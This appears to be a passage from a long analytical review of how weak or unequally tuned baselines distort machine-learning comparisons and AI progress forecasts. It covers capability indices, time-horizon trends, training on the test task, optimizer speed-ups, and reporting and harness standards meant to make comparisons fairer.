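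McGreivy and Hakim found an unusually direct sign that researchers leave out unfavourable comparisons. They looked at 60 papers on physics-informed neural networks, a popular method for solving equations. Specialists know this method is much slower than standard solvers on ordinary simulation problems, but only 8% of the abstracts mentioned its speed or computing requirements relative to a standard solver. Among 76 articles that claimed to beat standard solvers, 80% of the abstracts mentioned them. The two groups worked on similar equations, and the obvious difference between them was whether the comparison was flattering. If researchers in other fields behave the same way, those who tune a baseline properly and lose to it will often leave the comparison out of the paper, so weak baselines will be overrepresented in the comparisons that are published.

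Weak baselines can arise without dishonesty. Developers look for a mistake when their own method scores low, but have less reason to when a baseline does. Each decision is sensible, but together they favour the new method. McGreivy and Hakim describe most researchers in their field as well-intentioned, but more interested in finding where machine learning is useful than where it isn't. Lipton and Steinhardt (2018), in *Troubling Trends in Machine Learning Scholarship*, included their own work in their criticism of the field's habits: "We ourselves have fallen into these patterns, and likely will again".

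### How a weak score spreads

Later researchers can repeat a published low score without making any new mistake. Musgrave and colleagues traced some of the low scores in metric learning to one 2016 paper. Its implementation of contrastive loss, which learns from pairs of images, used only half as many pairs as there were images in a batch. In a batch of 32 images, that would be 16 of the 496 possible pairs. For triplet loss, another classic method, the paper set an important parameter to 1, when the best value is usually around 0.1. Most later papers cited the resulting scores instead of rerunning the old methods.

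A score copied from an older paper also reflects the technology used in that paper. One widely cited metric-learning paper from 2017 built its method on the image network ResNet50, while the competing methods had used the older GoogleNet. Before any metric learning, ResNet50's top result was a matching bird 48.7% of the time, compared with 41.1% for GoogleNet. Much of the paper's large reported gain therefore probably came from the network rather than the new method.

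A weak method can become a standard baseline. Several recommendation papers used neural collaborative filtering, a method from 2017, as a state-of-the-art baseline. Ferrari Dacrema and colleagues found that simple methods beat it on one of its two original datasets and that a standard linear model beat it on the other. A later method could therefore beat it when both were well tuned and still be no better than what was available before 2017.

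They found a complete example of such a chain in two neural methods for recommending scientific articles. The 2018 method always beat the 2015 method, which the newer method's developers had used as a baseline. On one dataset, the 2018 method's top 50 suggestions contained 7.7% of the articles a user wanted, while a simple method that compared articles by their content and readers found 18.4%. The 2018 method did better than the simple methods in some tests with longer lists of suggestions, but in most cases neither neural method beat the best simple one.

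Researchers seem less likely to repeat outdated scores when better ones are easy to find. In Ritzert's census, the rate was lower for the Open Graph Benchmark, a group of datasets whose maintainers keep a public list of the best results. Those datasets also differ from the rest in other ways, so the list may not fully explain the lower rate.

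## Do unequal baselines mislead forecasts of AI progress?

Unequal baselines can mislead forecasts, but researchers have measured the effect in only a few places. Newer models' lead over older ones trained with the same amount of computation largely disappeared once every model got the same practice. Most claimed speed-ups from new training algorithms also shrank against a well-tuned baseline. Forecasters often use two other trends, the rising scores of the best models and the growing length of the tasks AI agents can finish. Unequal testing may distort both, but it would have to be very uneven to explain most of either rise.

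### How Epoch AI turns scores into a trend

A single benchmark rarely gives forecasters a long record. Early models score near zero and later ones near 100%, so the benchmark separates only the models in between. The Epoch Capabilities Index gets around this by merging many benchmarks into one scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which they developed with funding from Google DeepMind. Each model m has a capability C, and each benchmark b has a difficulty D and a slope α. The predicted score is

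score(m, b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)),

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0% to 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty should score 50%. Software then finds the values that best fit all the known scores at once. This places two models on the same scale even if they never took the same test, as long as other models link their benchmarks.

The index now covers 264 models and 59 benchmarks. Epoch AI runs fewer than a quarter of the benchmarks itself:

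| Source of the scores | Number of benchmarks | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI's own runs | 13 | GPQA Diamond, FrontierMath, SWE-bench Verified |
| Outside leaderboards | 32 | DeepSWE, OSWorld 2.0, Humanity's Last Exam |
| Developers' reports | 14 | MMLU, GSM8K, HellaSwag |

Ho and colleagues acknowledge that imported scores on the same benchmark were generally produced with different scaffolds. Developers' scores are mostly on older benchmarks, so they probably matter most for the early part of the record.

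When a model has several scores on a benchmark, from different effort settings or hosting companies, Epoch AI keeps the highest. This prevents one bad run from lowering a model's score, but it slightly favors models that more people have tested, because the best of several noisy scores tends to be too high. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four benchmark scores.

Epoch AI's own runs can also understate what a model can do. Anthropic reported 65% on GPQA Diamond for the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, but Epoch AI averaged 55% over 16 runs, a difference it attributes to different settings. Three older open models scored between 13% and 15% on the same test, well below the 25% expected from guessing, because they often didn't give their answers in the required format.

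Ho and colleagues call for evaluation infrastructure that would let people compare scores "in an apples-to-apples way". They also warn that capability estimates can change with how testers run the models.

### A shortfall that stays the same

Suppose the best model's true capability at time t is C(t), and the tests understate it by h(t). The measured trend is C(t) − h(t), so its slope is the true slope minus the rate at which h changes. A constant h of 3 points lowers the line by 3 points without changing its slope. If h shrinks over time, the line rises faster than true capability does.

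A constant error still matters when it affects only one side of a comparison. In September 2026, Epoch AI found that the index's best score had risen by 14 points a year since OpenAI released the first reasoning models in September 2024. That is about 1.17 points a month, so under-testing that lowers a rival's score by 3 points makes the rival appear about 2.6 months (3/1.17) further behind.

Understated test scores could account for half of a leading Chinese model's apparent lag. Epoch AI gave Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, a score of 157.3. The trend in the best scores had passed that level in February, about 5.2 months earlier. If the tests understated Kimi K3's score by 3 points, its true lag was about 2.6 months. The 90% confidence interval for its score, 154.7 to 159.7, already allows a lag of about 3 to 7 months. Epoch AI calculates such intervals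 by resampling the data, which can't reveal an error that lowers all of a model's scores.

Nobody has shown that Chinese models' index scores are too low by this much. The mechanism is plausible because many of these models have open weights, and outside hosts often run such models badly. Keeping the highest score across hosts should reduce this problem. The lag could also look too short if a developer trains its model for popular benchmarks. The same arithmetic applies to lag estimates from the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government body that tests AI models, so they too are only as reliable as the test of the trailing model.

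Index points and benchmark percentage points are on different scales. In the original paper, GPT-5 was 0.84 units more capable than the June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and the two are 20 points apart on the current index, so one unit is worth roughly 24 index points. WinoGrande, a test of common sense, has a slope of 1 in the paper. A model that should have scored 50% there but scored 47% would look 0.12 units, or about 3 index points, less capable if judged on that result alone. The same error would matter less on a benchmark with a steeper slope. One bad score has little effect on the rating of a model with dozens of others, but it could noticeably lower the rating of a model with only four.

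### A shortfall that shrinks

The study of prompts on the HELM leaderboard gives a small example of the second error. Aali and colleagues report these averages over seven benchmarks, in percent, and the last column is the difference between them:

| Model and release date | HELM's prompt | Best prompting method | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | 61.0 | 65.9 | 4.9 |
| o3 Mini, January 2025 | 70.9 | 73.2 | 2.3 |
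| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | 64.8 | 69.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen3 4B, August 2025 | 47.8 | 60.4 | 12.6 |

Under HELM's prompt, o3 Mini leads GPT-4o by 9.9 points, but with each model's best method it leads by 7.3. OpenAI released the two models less than nine months apart, so a forecaster who drew a line through their scores would estimate an improvement of 13.7 points a year under HELM's prompt and 10.1 with the best methods. About a quarter of the apparent speed therefore comes from the prompt. Each score has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the 2.6-point change in the lead could be partly or wholly chance. Using the same questions for both models and both prompts should cancel some of that noise, but the averages alone don't show how much.

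The other rows show that the shortfall doesn't simply shrink with time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet came out a few weeks after o3 Mini, and its lead over GPT-4o is 3.8 points under HELM's prompt and 3.9 with the best methods. Qwen3 4B is the newest of the four and has by far the largest shortfall. Unlike the others, o3 Mini reasons before answering even when the prompt doesn't ask it to. The slope error is therefore most likely when a trend runs from models that answer at once to models that reason first.

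The index bends most sharply at that point. Epoch AI estimates growth of 6 points a year for the best non-reasoning models and 14 for the best reasoning models. Testing models without prompting them to write out their reasoning would exaggerate the jump between the two groups. But Epoch AI asks every model for a chain of thought on GPQA Diamond and two of its mathematics tests, which removes this source of exaggeration from those results.

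The growth rate since September 2024 is fitted only to reasoning models, over about 21 months. If the tests understated the first of those models by 3 points and the last by nothing, with a steady decline in between, the error would add about 1.7 points a year, and the true rate would be about 12.3 rather than 14. To explain the whole difference between 6 and 14 points a year, the understatement would have had to shrink by about 14 points in those 21 months. That is as large as the gap on the index between GPT-4o and o1, OpenAI's first full reasoning model, so an error of that size seems very unlikely.

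Smaller changes in the growth rate are harder to interpret. Ho and colleagues tested their method for detecting accelerations on simulated data with steady progress, and it raised a false alarm 38% of the time on average. In the real data, it found a near-doubling of the growth rate in the spring of 2024. If testers had started giving new models better scaffolds at about that time, the data would have shown a similar acceleration. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* therefore looks at four measures, including a mathematics index built from individual questions on tests that Epoch AI mostly runs itself. It finds evidence of acceleration in the capabilities index and some of the other measures.

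### Task length as a measure of progress

METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, measures progress by a model's 50% time horizon, which is how long people take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) uses tasks from collections in programming and machine-learning research. One of the easiest is to identify which of several files is a shell script, which takes a person about three seconds. According to Ho and colleagues, METR's researchers found that the horizon had been doubling about every seven months, and possibly every four months from 2024.

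Because the horizon grows exponentially, a forecaster can convert an error in measuring it into months of progress. If a model's true horizon is two hours but a poor scaffold lowers the measured horizon to 80 minutes, the measurement is too low by a factor of 1.5, or 0.58 doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, the model would look 2.3 months further behind than it is.

The slope of the trend is less sensitive to such errors. A horizon that doubles every seven months doubles 3.4 times in two years. If testers understated the first model's horizon by a factor of 1.5 and measured the last correctly, that error would account for 0.58 of those doublings, and the true doubling time would be 8.4 months. To make a true doubling time of 14 months look like seven, they would have had to understate the first model's horizon more than threefold.

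The choice of scaffold could plausibly cause an error of the smaller size. In Epoch AI's experiments on SWE-bench Verified, one of the collections METR's paper draws on, switching scaffolds moved scores by up to 15% and tended to matter more for weaker models. If METR ran its older models in worse scaffolds than its newer ones, the trend would be somewhat too steep. But a 15% change in benchmark score doesn't mean a 15% change in time horizon, so those experiments don't show how large the error would be.

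The agreement between METR's trend and the Epoch index supports both measures, but less strongly than it appears to. Ho and colleagues found that a model's index score predicts the logarithm of its time horizon well, with an R² of 0.85. Both measures could still share an error if testers generally get better at running new kinds of model over time. The current index also includes METR's time horizons as one of its 59 benchmarks, so the two are no longer fully independent.

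### Giving every model the same practice

A good prompt can't always make up for a model's lack of training on a type of task. If one model's training included thousands of multiple-choice questions and another's included none, the first will do better on a multiple-choice exam even if both have learned the same facts. This kind of training differs from leaked test data because the model needn't have seen any of the actual test questions. Dominguez-Olmedo, Dorner and Hardt (2024), in *Training on the Test Task Confounds Evaluation and Emergence*, measured how much of the progress in open models came from it.

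They tested 56 base models with between 70 million and 70 billion parameters. They chose November 2023 as the dividing line because developers' reports from about then began to mention practices such as adding instructions and worked answers to the training text. To compare models of different sizes, they fitted the formula

A = α × max(0, log C − c) + θN + r.

Here A is accuracy, C is training compute, c is the point at which scores start to rise above guessing, and r is the score from guessing. N is 1 for newer models and 0 for older ones, so θ is the newer models' average advantage at equal training compute. θ was about 7 percentage points on MMLU and 19 on GSM8K.

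Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues then trained all 56 models on the same practice material, about 100,000 multiple-choice questions for MMLU and 600,000 mathematics examples for GSM8K. Older models improved far more than newer ones. Afterwards θ was small on both benchmarks and no longer statistically significant.

Two further experiments support their explanation. In the first, they gave only some of the older models this practice, and those models outperformed the rest by about as much as the newer models had. Giving all the models more practice removed the lead. In the second, they changed the question format. On ARC-Challenge and HellaSwag, newer models had no significant advantage in the usual cloze format but a large one when the options were lettered. On MMLU, which normally has lettered options, the advantage disappeared in the cloze format. Newer models had apparently become better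 at answering multiple-choice questions without knowing much more.

The GSM8K result is harder to interpret. Training on 600,000 mathematics examples may teach a model some mathematics as well as the form of the test. If newer models did better because their developers had included such material from the start, their advantage is a real improvement that would benefit users, even though the experiment shows that it came from training data.

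Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues plotted the best score available at each level of training compute, before and after November 2023, and measured progress as the area between the two curves. Equal practice reduced that area to a sixth of its size. This is direct evidence of a slope error, but only in progress per unit of training compute. Models also improved because developers spent more on training, and equal practice doesn't remove that gain. Some of the remaining progress also had practical value, since the newer Llama 3 8B roughly matched Llama 2 70B, which took a similar amount of computation to train but costs much more to run.

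A follow-up, *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (Wang and Heckel, 2026), applied the idea to models trained to reason. Suitable practice material is hard to find for such models, and giving one small model different sets of 1,000 practice examples changed its score on MATH-500 by over 16%. Wang and Heckel replaced the practice set with two rounds of reinforcement learning. The first uses a single problem with a known answer. In the second, the model repeatedly answers the test questions and is rewarded for matching its own most common answer, so this round doesn't use the answer key.

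In published scores, fine-tuned versions of Qwen2.5-Math-7B beat the base model by an average of 27 points. The gap nearly vanished after Wang and Heckel gave every model the same two rounds of training. DeepSeek's distilled model, which had learned from a stronger model's solutions, kept its lead, so the method doesn't make all models equal. When Wang and Heckel trained the models on half the test questions, the models scored nearly the same on that half as on the other, which is evidence against memorisation.

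The paper concludes that many reported gains reflect familiarity with the task rather than better reasoning. Its experiment can't fully separate the two, because many of the fine-tuned models had also undergone reinforcement learning. If that training improves reasoning, it should improve the base model's reasoning too. The result does show that the base model could catch up with very little labelled data, so the original 27-point gap is a poor measure of what the more elaborate methods added.

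### Faster training against a tuned baseline

Forecasters also want to know how quickly developers are learning to train models with less computation. Some of the evidence comes from papers on optimizers, the rules that determine how a model's parameters change after each batch of training examples. Many papers since 2023 have claimed that a new optimizer trains language models 1.4 to 2 times as fast as AdamW, the usual baseline.

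In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Wen, Hall and colleagues compared AdamW with ten alternatives. They tuned every optimizer by changing one setting at a time, keeping any change that clearly helped, and repeating until nothing improved. For the larger models they retuned only the settings that mattered, and for the largest they predicted good values from the smaller runs. They calculated the speed-up by dividing the amount of text AdamW would need to reach a given prediction error by the amount the new optimizer needed, so a speed-up of 2 means the new optimizer needs half as much text.

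| Model size | Speed-up of the best alternatives over tuned AdamW |
|---|---|
| 0.1 billion parameters | up to 1.4 times |
| 0.3 to 0.5 billion | about 1.3 times |
| 1.2 billion | about 1.1 times |

Several earlier papers had used AdamW with settings based on those for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. On a model with 100 million parameters, Wen and colleagues made AdamW up to twice as fast by changing only its learning rate. Tuning one baseline setting could therefore produce the entire speed-up that many papers claimed for a new optimizer. The developers of one alternative, Soap, had tuned AdamW separately. Their claimed speed-up of 1.4 times was among the lowest and the closest to what Wen and colleagues found.

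Giving both optimizers identical settings would also have been unfair. Weight decay, which keeps parameters from growing too large, works best at about 0.1 for AdamW and 0.6 for Lion, a similar optimizer, so a shared value would handicap one or the other.

At 1.2 billion parameters, the alternatives' remaining advantage over AdamW no longer improved benchmark results. With the most training text, AdamW averaged 67.2% on ten benchmarks and Muon, one of the best alternatives, averaged 67.0%. Wen and colleagues' extrapolation suggests Muon would do slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters with a modest amount of text, but they didn't train a model that large, and Moonshot chose a version of Muon for its far larger Kimi K2. A study published at about the same time ranked the alternatives differently, which Wen and colleagues mainly attribute to its smaller training batches. The finding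 that small-scale speed-ups shrink with better tuning is better supported than any prediction about the largest models.

### From speed-ups to algorithmic progress

Algorithmic progress usually means the fall in the training compute needed to reach a given level of capability. One way to estimate it is to multiply the gains claimed for individual inventions. If an optimizer's real gain is 1.1 times but the estimate uses the published figure of 2, that error alone makes the total 1.8 times too high.

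Multiplying the gains from separate improvements can overstate progress even if each gain is correct. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) measured several improvements separately on small models. The gains multiplied to 21.7, but a model with all the improvements was only 7.9 times as efficient as the baseline. Some of the improvements evidently overlapped, as with search engines that each beat a weak baseline.

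Researchers re-examined an influential 2024 estimate that language models had become about 22,000 times as efficient between 2012 and 2023. They trained the models themselves instead of relying on published comparisons. They compared the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with a baseline LSTM, a kind of network that was common before it. They tuned the learning rate in the same way for both and used the LSTM design that did best in their tests. At small scale, they could account for less than a 100-fold improvement, including inventions they hadn't tested.

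Most of the remaining efficiency gain seems to depend on scale. The Transformer needed about one-eighth as much computation as the LSTM to reach an easy target, but one twenty-ninth as much to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated to 2023 along the general trend in notable models' training budgets and estimated a total gain of 3,360 times. On a logarithmic scale, 88% of that gain came from the move from LSTMs to Transformers and a better balance between model size and training text. They extrapolated a long way, since their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters.

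The choice of baseline matters even when everyone tunes it well, because the Transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with the training budget. If budgets kept growing for five years and nobody invented anything, algorithms would seem to improve every year when measured against an LSTM, but not at all when measured against the first Transformer. A forecaster who extrapolates the trend measured against the LSTM is assuming that budgets will keep growing.

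Gundlach and colleagues also cite Whitfill's 2025 argument that the 22,000-fold estimate may be about ten times too high. More efficient models have also tended to have larger training budgets, so the original analysis may have credited algorithms with some of the gains from larger budgets.

The other common approach compares whole models. Ho and colleagues assume that capability rises with the logarithm of training compute F,

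C = k log F + b,

and treat a rise in b as algorithmic progress. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, each of which includes several sizes trained in the same way. Averaging the three gave 0.168. Among leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

The yearly factor depends exponentially on the rise in b, which magnifies the effect of unequal testing. If tests understated capability by 0.05 units less each year, or roughly 1.2 index points, the true rise in b would be 0.247 and the yearly factor would fall from about 6 to 4.3. Testing can also make the estimate of algorithmic progress too low. If small Llama models lose more points to awkward prompts than large ones do, capability seems to depend more on compute than it does, which makes k too high. Nobody has measured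 either effect in these data, and both are small compared with the uncertainty in k. Ho and colleagues' estimates ranged from no improvement to a factor of 50 a year, depending on which Llama generation they used.

Other recent estimates vary almost as widely, though *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, an essay revised in February 2026, lists three that nearly agree. An Epoch AI estimate has the compute requirement halving about every eight months, a factor of 2.8 a year, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, guessed a factor of about 4. The third, from *The Price of Progress* (2025), concerns the cost of running models rather than training them. The price of reaching a given benchmark score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year, and the researchers estimated the contribution of algorithms at about 3 after removing the effects of competition and cheaper hardware.

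MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* gives a far higher figure. It measures how quickly the minimum compute needed to match an existing capability level falls, using Epoch AI's compute estimates and scores from Artificial Analysis's index. This method is sensitive to how well testers ran the early models. If a poor test scored an efficient early model just below a level it had really reached, a later, larger model would be recorded as the first to reach it. The compute requirement would then appear to start higher and fall faster. A few such errors could noticeably steepen the trend, though they are unlikely to explain most of the difference between 60 and 3. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a survey of such estimates, concludes that software progress looks very fast but cautions against trusting the specific numbers.

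## Which reporting norms and shared tests make comparisons fairer?

Shared test software and equal tuning help most directly, because they change how researchers run the baseline. Reporting rules take much less effort, but they only make a badly run baseline easier to spot. Each remedy addresses only some kinds of weak baseline, and the evidence that they work is uneven.

### Reporting how a rival was run

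*REFORMS* (Kapoor, Cantrell and colleagues, 2023) presents a 32-item checklist for research that uses machine learning to support a scientific claim. One item requires authors to justify that they compared their model with appropriate baselines. The guidance adds that they should say how they trained and optimised those baselines, since a baseline chosen by a different method from the new model may be weak. An honest answer would reveal one-sided tuning or a missing simple method. The checklist isn't meant for papers that introduce new methods, where many of the weak baselines in this literature appear, but Kapoor and colleagues think parts of it could help there too.

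About half of the papers submitted to NeurIPS in 2018 came with the code and data needed to reproduce them. In 2019 the conference introduced a checklist that recommended sharing these materials but didn't require it, and the proportion rose to over 75%. The checklist probably helped, though a before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes. Sharing code doesn't improve the baseline, however. Ritzert still found that 37% of the tables with results for Peptides-struct, a graph-learning dataset that appeared in 2022, gave a baseline a score well below one available elsewhere.

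Authors need to release their materials when they publish. Kapoor and colleagues cite a survey of 1,792 papers whose authors had promised to share data on request, and 93% of them did not share it. For these comparisons, the most useful files are the trained models, whose release Chandak and colleagues called for, and the models' individual replies. With saved replies, anyone can try a different parser without running the model again, as Verma did with three parsers on one set of answers. The replies can't show how the baseline would have done with a better prompt, and publishing them may reveal the questions in a private benchmark.

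Conference rules also apply to fewer of the important comparisons than they used to. Baack, Buschek and Bohacek (2026) find in *Unsteady Metrics and Benchmarking Cultures of AI Model Builders* that developers now establish and compare what their models can do mainly through press releases and company blog posts, which aren't peer reviewed.

The nearest equivalent for companies is *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. One of its 28 criteria covers elicitation. At a minimum, the company must describe how it prompted the model, whether it kept the best of several answers, and which tools and scaffold it used. For full credit, it must also explain how it designed the prompts and give the sampling settings and the limits on time or tokens.

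STREAM applies these criteria to the developer's own model, and its "baseline" is mainly human expert performance. But the same details would also reveal when a rival model was tested badly. Just as poor elicitation makes a developer's own model look harmless in a safety test, it makes a rival look weak in a launch table.

The table adapts the STREAM criteria to a rival's score on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The model and all the numbers in the table are invented.

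| What readers need to know | Entry for "Model B" |
|---|---|
| Version and access | March release, through its developer's own service, June 3–5 |
| Prompt | Full text in the appendix; options in random order |
| Settings | Temperature 1.0, highest reasoning effort, limit of 64,000 tokens, no tools |
| Scoring | Parser code released; no answer found in 6 of 1,584 replies; no failed requests |
| Result | 74.0%, the average of eight runs; standard error about 3 points |
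| Tuning | Ten prompts tried for Model B and ten for the new model, on separate questions |
| Developer's published score | 75.1%, within the margin of error |
| Files | All 1,584 replies |

The rows on tuning and on the developer's published score go further than STREAM and would reveal the most about unequal treatment.

Company reports did not reach this level of detail in 2025. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) applied STREAM to the reports for OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. None gave full details of elicitation for any test. On its best-documented test, the o3 report at least partly met 11 of 20 applicable criteria, while the Gemini report never met more than 5 of 19. These were among the most detailed reports of their time, so others probably disclosed less. All three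 came out before STREAM, so they can't show whether the standard changes what companies disclose.

Describing a test that someone has already run shouldn't take long, though a common objection to such rules is that they slow publication. McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that companies write these reports on aggressive commercial schedules, and offer a three-page template to save time. Verifying a test can take much more work. Kapoor and colleagues recount how two editors of a special journal issue spent 13 months trying to reproduce the results of 12 papers from their code and data, and succeeded with seven. Outsiders will therefore often have to verify a launch table after the launch.

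### One harness for every model

A shared evaluation harness prevents some mismatches that readers could otherwise only learn about from a report. If every model goes through the same software, the competitor can't get a stricter parser or a score copied from a different setup. EleutherAI's harness and HELM provide this for question-and-answer tests. OLMES, a written standard from Gu and colleagues, specifies how to format and score tests. Models need to be scored with the same code because implementation can change the results. In the case of the early Open LLM Leaderboard, LLaMA-65B's score on the same exam differed by 15 points between implementations.

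Testers should report the version and settings of their harness as well as its name, because harnesses can run the same benchmark differently. Epoch AI compared how popular programs run GPQA Diamond. EleutherAI's harness sets the temperature to 0 for models reached over the internet, OpenAI's simple-evals uses 0.5, and the code OpenAI released with gpt-oss uses 1.0. Simple-evals also gives older GPT models a system message (a background instruction that precedes the question) of one short sentence, two Claude models a long one, and reasoning models none. Such differences now seem to matter little on GPQA Diamond, but testers can't assume the same of other benchmarks.

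Developers should also report which version of a test's tasks they used. Princeton's Holistic Agent Leaderboard lists results for two versions of τ-bench's airline tasks, in which an agent deals with customers. Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 52.8% on the original tasks and 71.8% on the version labelled "clean". Its lead over Gemini 2.5 Flash is 5.6 points on the original tasks and 12.8 on the clean ones. A developer who ran a new model on the clean tasks and copied Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from the original ones could report a 19-point gain even if the new model were no better.

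A shared configuration can favour one model, as HELM's prompt favoured o3 Mini, and it can also hide a real difference. OpenAI tested o1 and o3 on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers laboratory troubleshooting, using questions with one correct option, and both models scored 59%. SecureBio, which made the test, later required models to pick out every correct option, and o3 scored 44% while o1 scored 35%. Reed and colleagues suggest that scores on the easier format had reached their ceiling. OpenAI had used an early version with slightly different questions, so the format may not explain the whole change.

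One partial remedy is to publish how sensitive each model is to changes in the prompt. The Princeton leaderboard includes a score for this, with higher numbers meaning the agent is more robust. On GAIA, a test of general assistants, Gemini 2.5 Flash gets 0.69 and the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash gets 0.88. If the older model loses to the newer one under a single prompt, readers have reason to ask for results from a second prompt.

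Agents are harder to standardise because each needs a scaffold. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the paper behind the Princeton project, presents a harness that accepts different scaffolds with small changes to their code, tracks costs and records every call to the model. The researchers used it for 21,730 agent runs across nine models and nine benchmarks, which cost about $40,000, or $1.84 a run. They note that scaffolds greatly affect accuracy and cost, but that people rarely compare them.

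Epoch AI advised using a standard scaffold, such as mini-SWE-agent, to compare models and a leading product to measure the frontier. It separated the two uses because a tester who customises the scaffold for each model may end up adjusting it until the benchmark score rises, which makes the models' scores hard to compare.

Each choice has a drawback. A standard scaffold may lack tools that one of the models would use well, which lowers that model's score. A score from a leading product reflects both the model and the product. If Claude Code with a Claude model beats Codex with a GPT model, a firm choosing between the two programming agents can use the result, but a researcher can't tell how much the models contributed. The comparison is unfair when a developer runs its own model in a polished product and the rival in a bare scaffold. Reporting both models in both kinds of setup would avoid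 that, at about twice the cost.

### Equal effort for every model

Tuning each model's prompt on data separate from the test corrects the disadvantage that a shared prompt can create. This remedy is among the best supported. In experiments by Jeong and colleagues, medical models outperformed their base models overall when they shared a prompt, but did worse when each model had its own. Tuning is also cheap for ordinary questions, since the most expensive prompt search by Aali and colleagues cost less than $10.

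A rule that the new model and its baselines get the same stated tuning budget would also be easy to check. The budget needn't be large, because most of the gain from tuning comes from the first few tries.

The cost objection is stronger for agents. At $1.84 a run, trying eight configurations of one baseline on 100 tasks would cost about $1,500, and ten baselines would cost about $15,000. A company launching a leading model can easily afford that, but a university group may not be able to. The group could tune on a small sample of tasks, or compare its method with fewer baselines and run those properly.

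A less demanding safeguard is to rerun the rival and report either the new score or the developer's published one, whichever is higher. This protects against both a botched rerun and a published score that was too low. Limozin and colleagues in effect met this standard, since their corrected training method beat both their own score for the rival method LUFFY and the higher score its developers had reported.

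Taking the higher score slightly favors the rival. If two runs differ only by random noise with a standard deviation of 1 point, the higher score will be 0.56 points too high on average. This bias seems acceptable because the developer who publishes the comparison has an incentive to err in the other direction.

The rule works only when the two scores come from the same kind of test. Applying it to OpenAI's launch table would have added HealthBench Professional scores from a different grading procedure and an OSWorld 2.0 score from tasks that Anthropic had repaired. The rule therefore works best for simple benchmarks with fixed questions and answers. It also doesn't help when both scores are too low, for example because neither tester found a good prompt.

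### The same practice before the test

Moritz Hardt, a computer scientist at the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, worked with Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues on their study of unequal practice. He advocates giving each AI model the same training on a task before testing it. In an essay for the institute, *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, he compares a weaker student who crammed for an exam with a better one who didn't. Someone who wants the better student has to adjust for preparation, and giving models the same training makes that adjustment.

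Quanta Magazine's *He Wants AI Benchmarking To Be a Science, Not a Dark Art* (2026), an October interview with Hardt about his new book, describes him as believing that benchmarks are fundamentally broken but can be fixed. He calls them "the mistake that made machine learning". Hardt thinks benchmarks are useful for ranking models. Scores rarely carry over from one dataset to another, but in image recognition the rankings did. When researchers trained the main designs of the 2010s on a dataset built to differ as much as possible from ImageNet, the standard benchmark, the designs finished in the same order. Rankings of language models are much less stable, in his view partly because nobody outside a company knows what its models were trained on.

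In *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026) tried to make comparisons fairer by tuning 61 open models for each of 24 benchmarks before testing them. For each benchmark, they trained every model on the same examples, up to 50,000, at three learning rates. They kept the version of each model that did best on validation data and ran it on the test questions.

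They measured how well two benchmarks agree with Kendall's τ. To calculate it, take every pair of models and check whether both benchmarks put the two in the same order. Then

τ = (share of pairs in the same order) − (share in the opposite order).

Identical rankings give a τ of 1, and unrelated ones give about 0. The extra training raised the average τ between benchmarks from 0.52 to 0.76, which means that the share of pairs of models ranked in opposite orders on two benchmarks fell from roughly 24% to roughly 12%. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. The largest changes came on benchmarks that had looked like outliers, such as NQ-Open, a set of factual questions, whose average τ with the others rose from 0.23 to 0.74.

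Agreement alone doesn't prove that the new rankings are right, since the training could have imposed some irrelevant order on every benchmark. Zhang and colleagues have evidence against this. Before any extra training, they measured how well the base models predicted ordinary text written in 2025, after the models' release. That ranking agreed well with the benchmark rankings after training, with an average τ of 0.78, so the order seems to reflect something the models already had. For models trained to follow instructions, τ was only 0.51. They also left out six benchmarks on which the training had gone wrong, for example because more than a fifth of the models failed to improve, which may make the method look slightly better than it is.

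The method catches a baseline that is weak because it is older or has had less training on the kind of task being tested. It takes a lot of computation, since testing 61 models on 24 benchmarks at three learning rates requires 4,392 training runs. Zhang and colleagues reply that testers would need fewer benchmarks if each one's ranking held on the others. A bigger problem is that many newer benchmarks come without training data and some companies don't make it easy to fine-tune their models, so the method can't settle many of the comparisons in launch tables. It also measures what a model could do after further training, so someone who will use a model as it comes should still look at ordinary scores, as Zhang and colleagues say.

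Wang and Heckel's version doesn't need a separate practice set, and it made the rankings on two mathematics benchmarks, GSM8K and MathQA, much more consistent. It still requires permission to train the model.

Equal practice might also reduce gaming. *Leaderboard Incentives* models a benchmark as a game in which each developer decides how much to train for the test. In a Nash equilibrium, no developer would gain by changing only its own choice. The paper proves that current benchmarks have no such equilibrium, so some developer always has a reason to change its choice. If testers give every model further training before testing it, there is exactly one equilibrium under mild conditions, and it ranks the models by their underlying quality. The proof assumes idealised developers, and real ones may find ways to game the new test that it doesn't cover.

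### Letting software look for a better baseline

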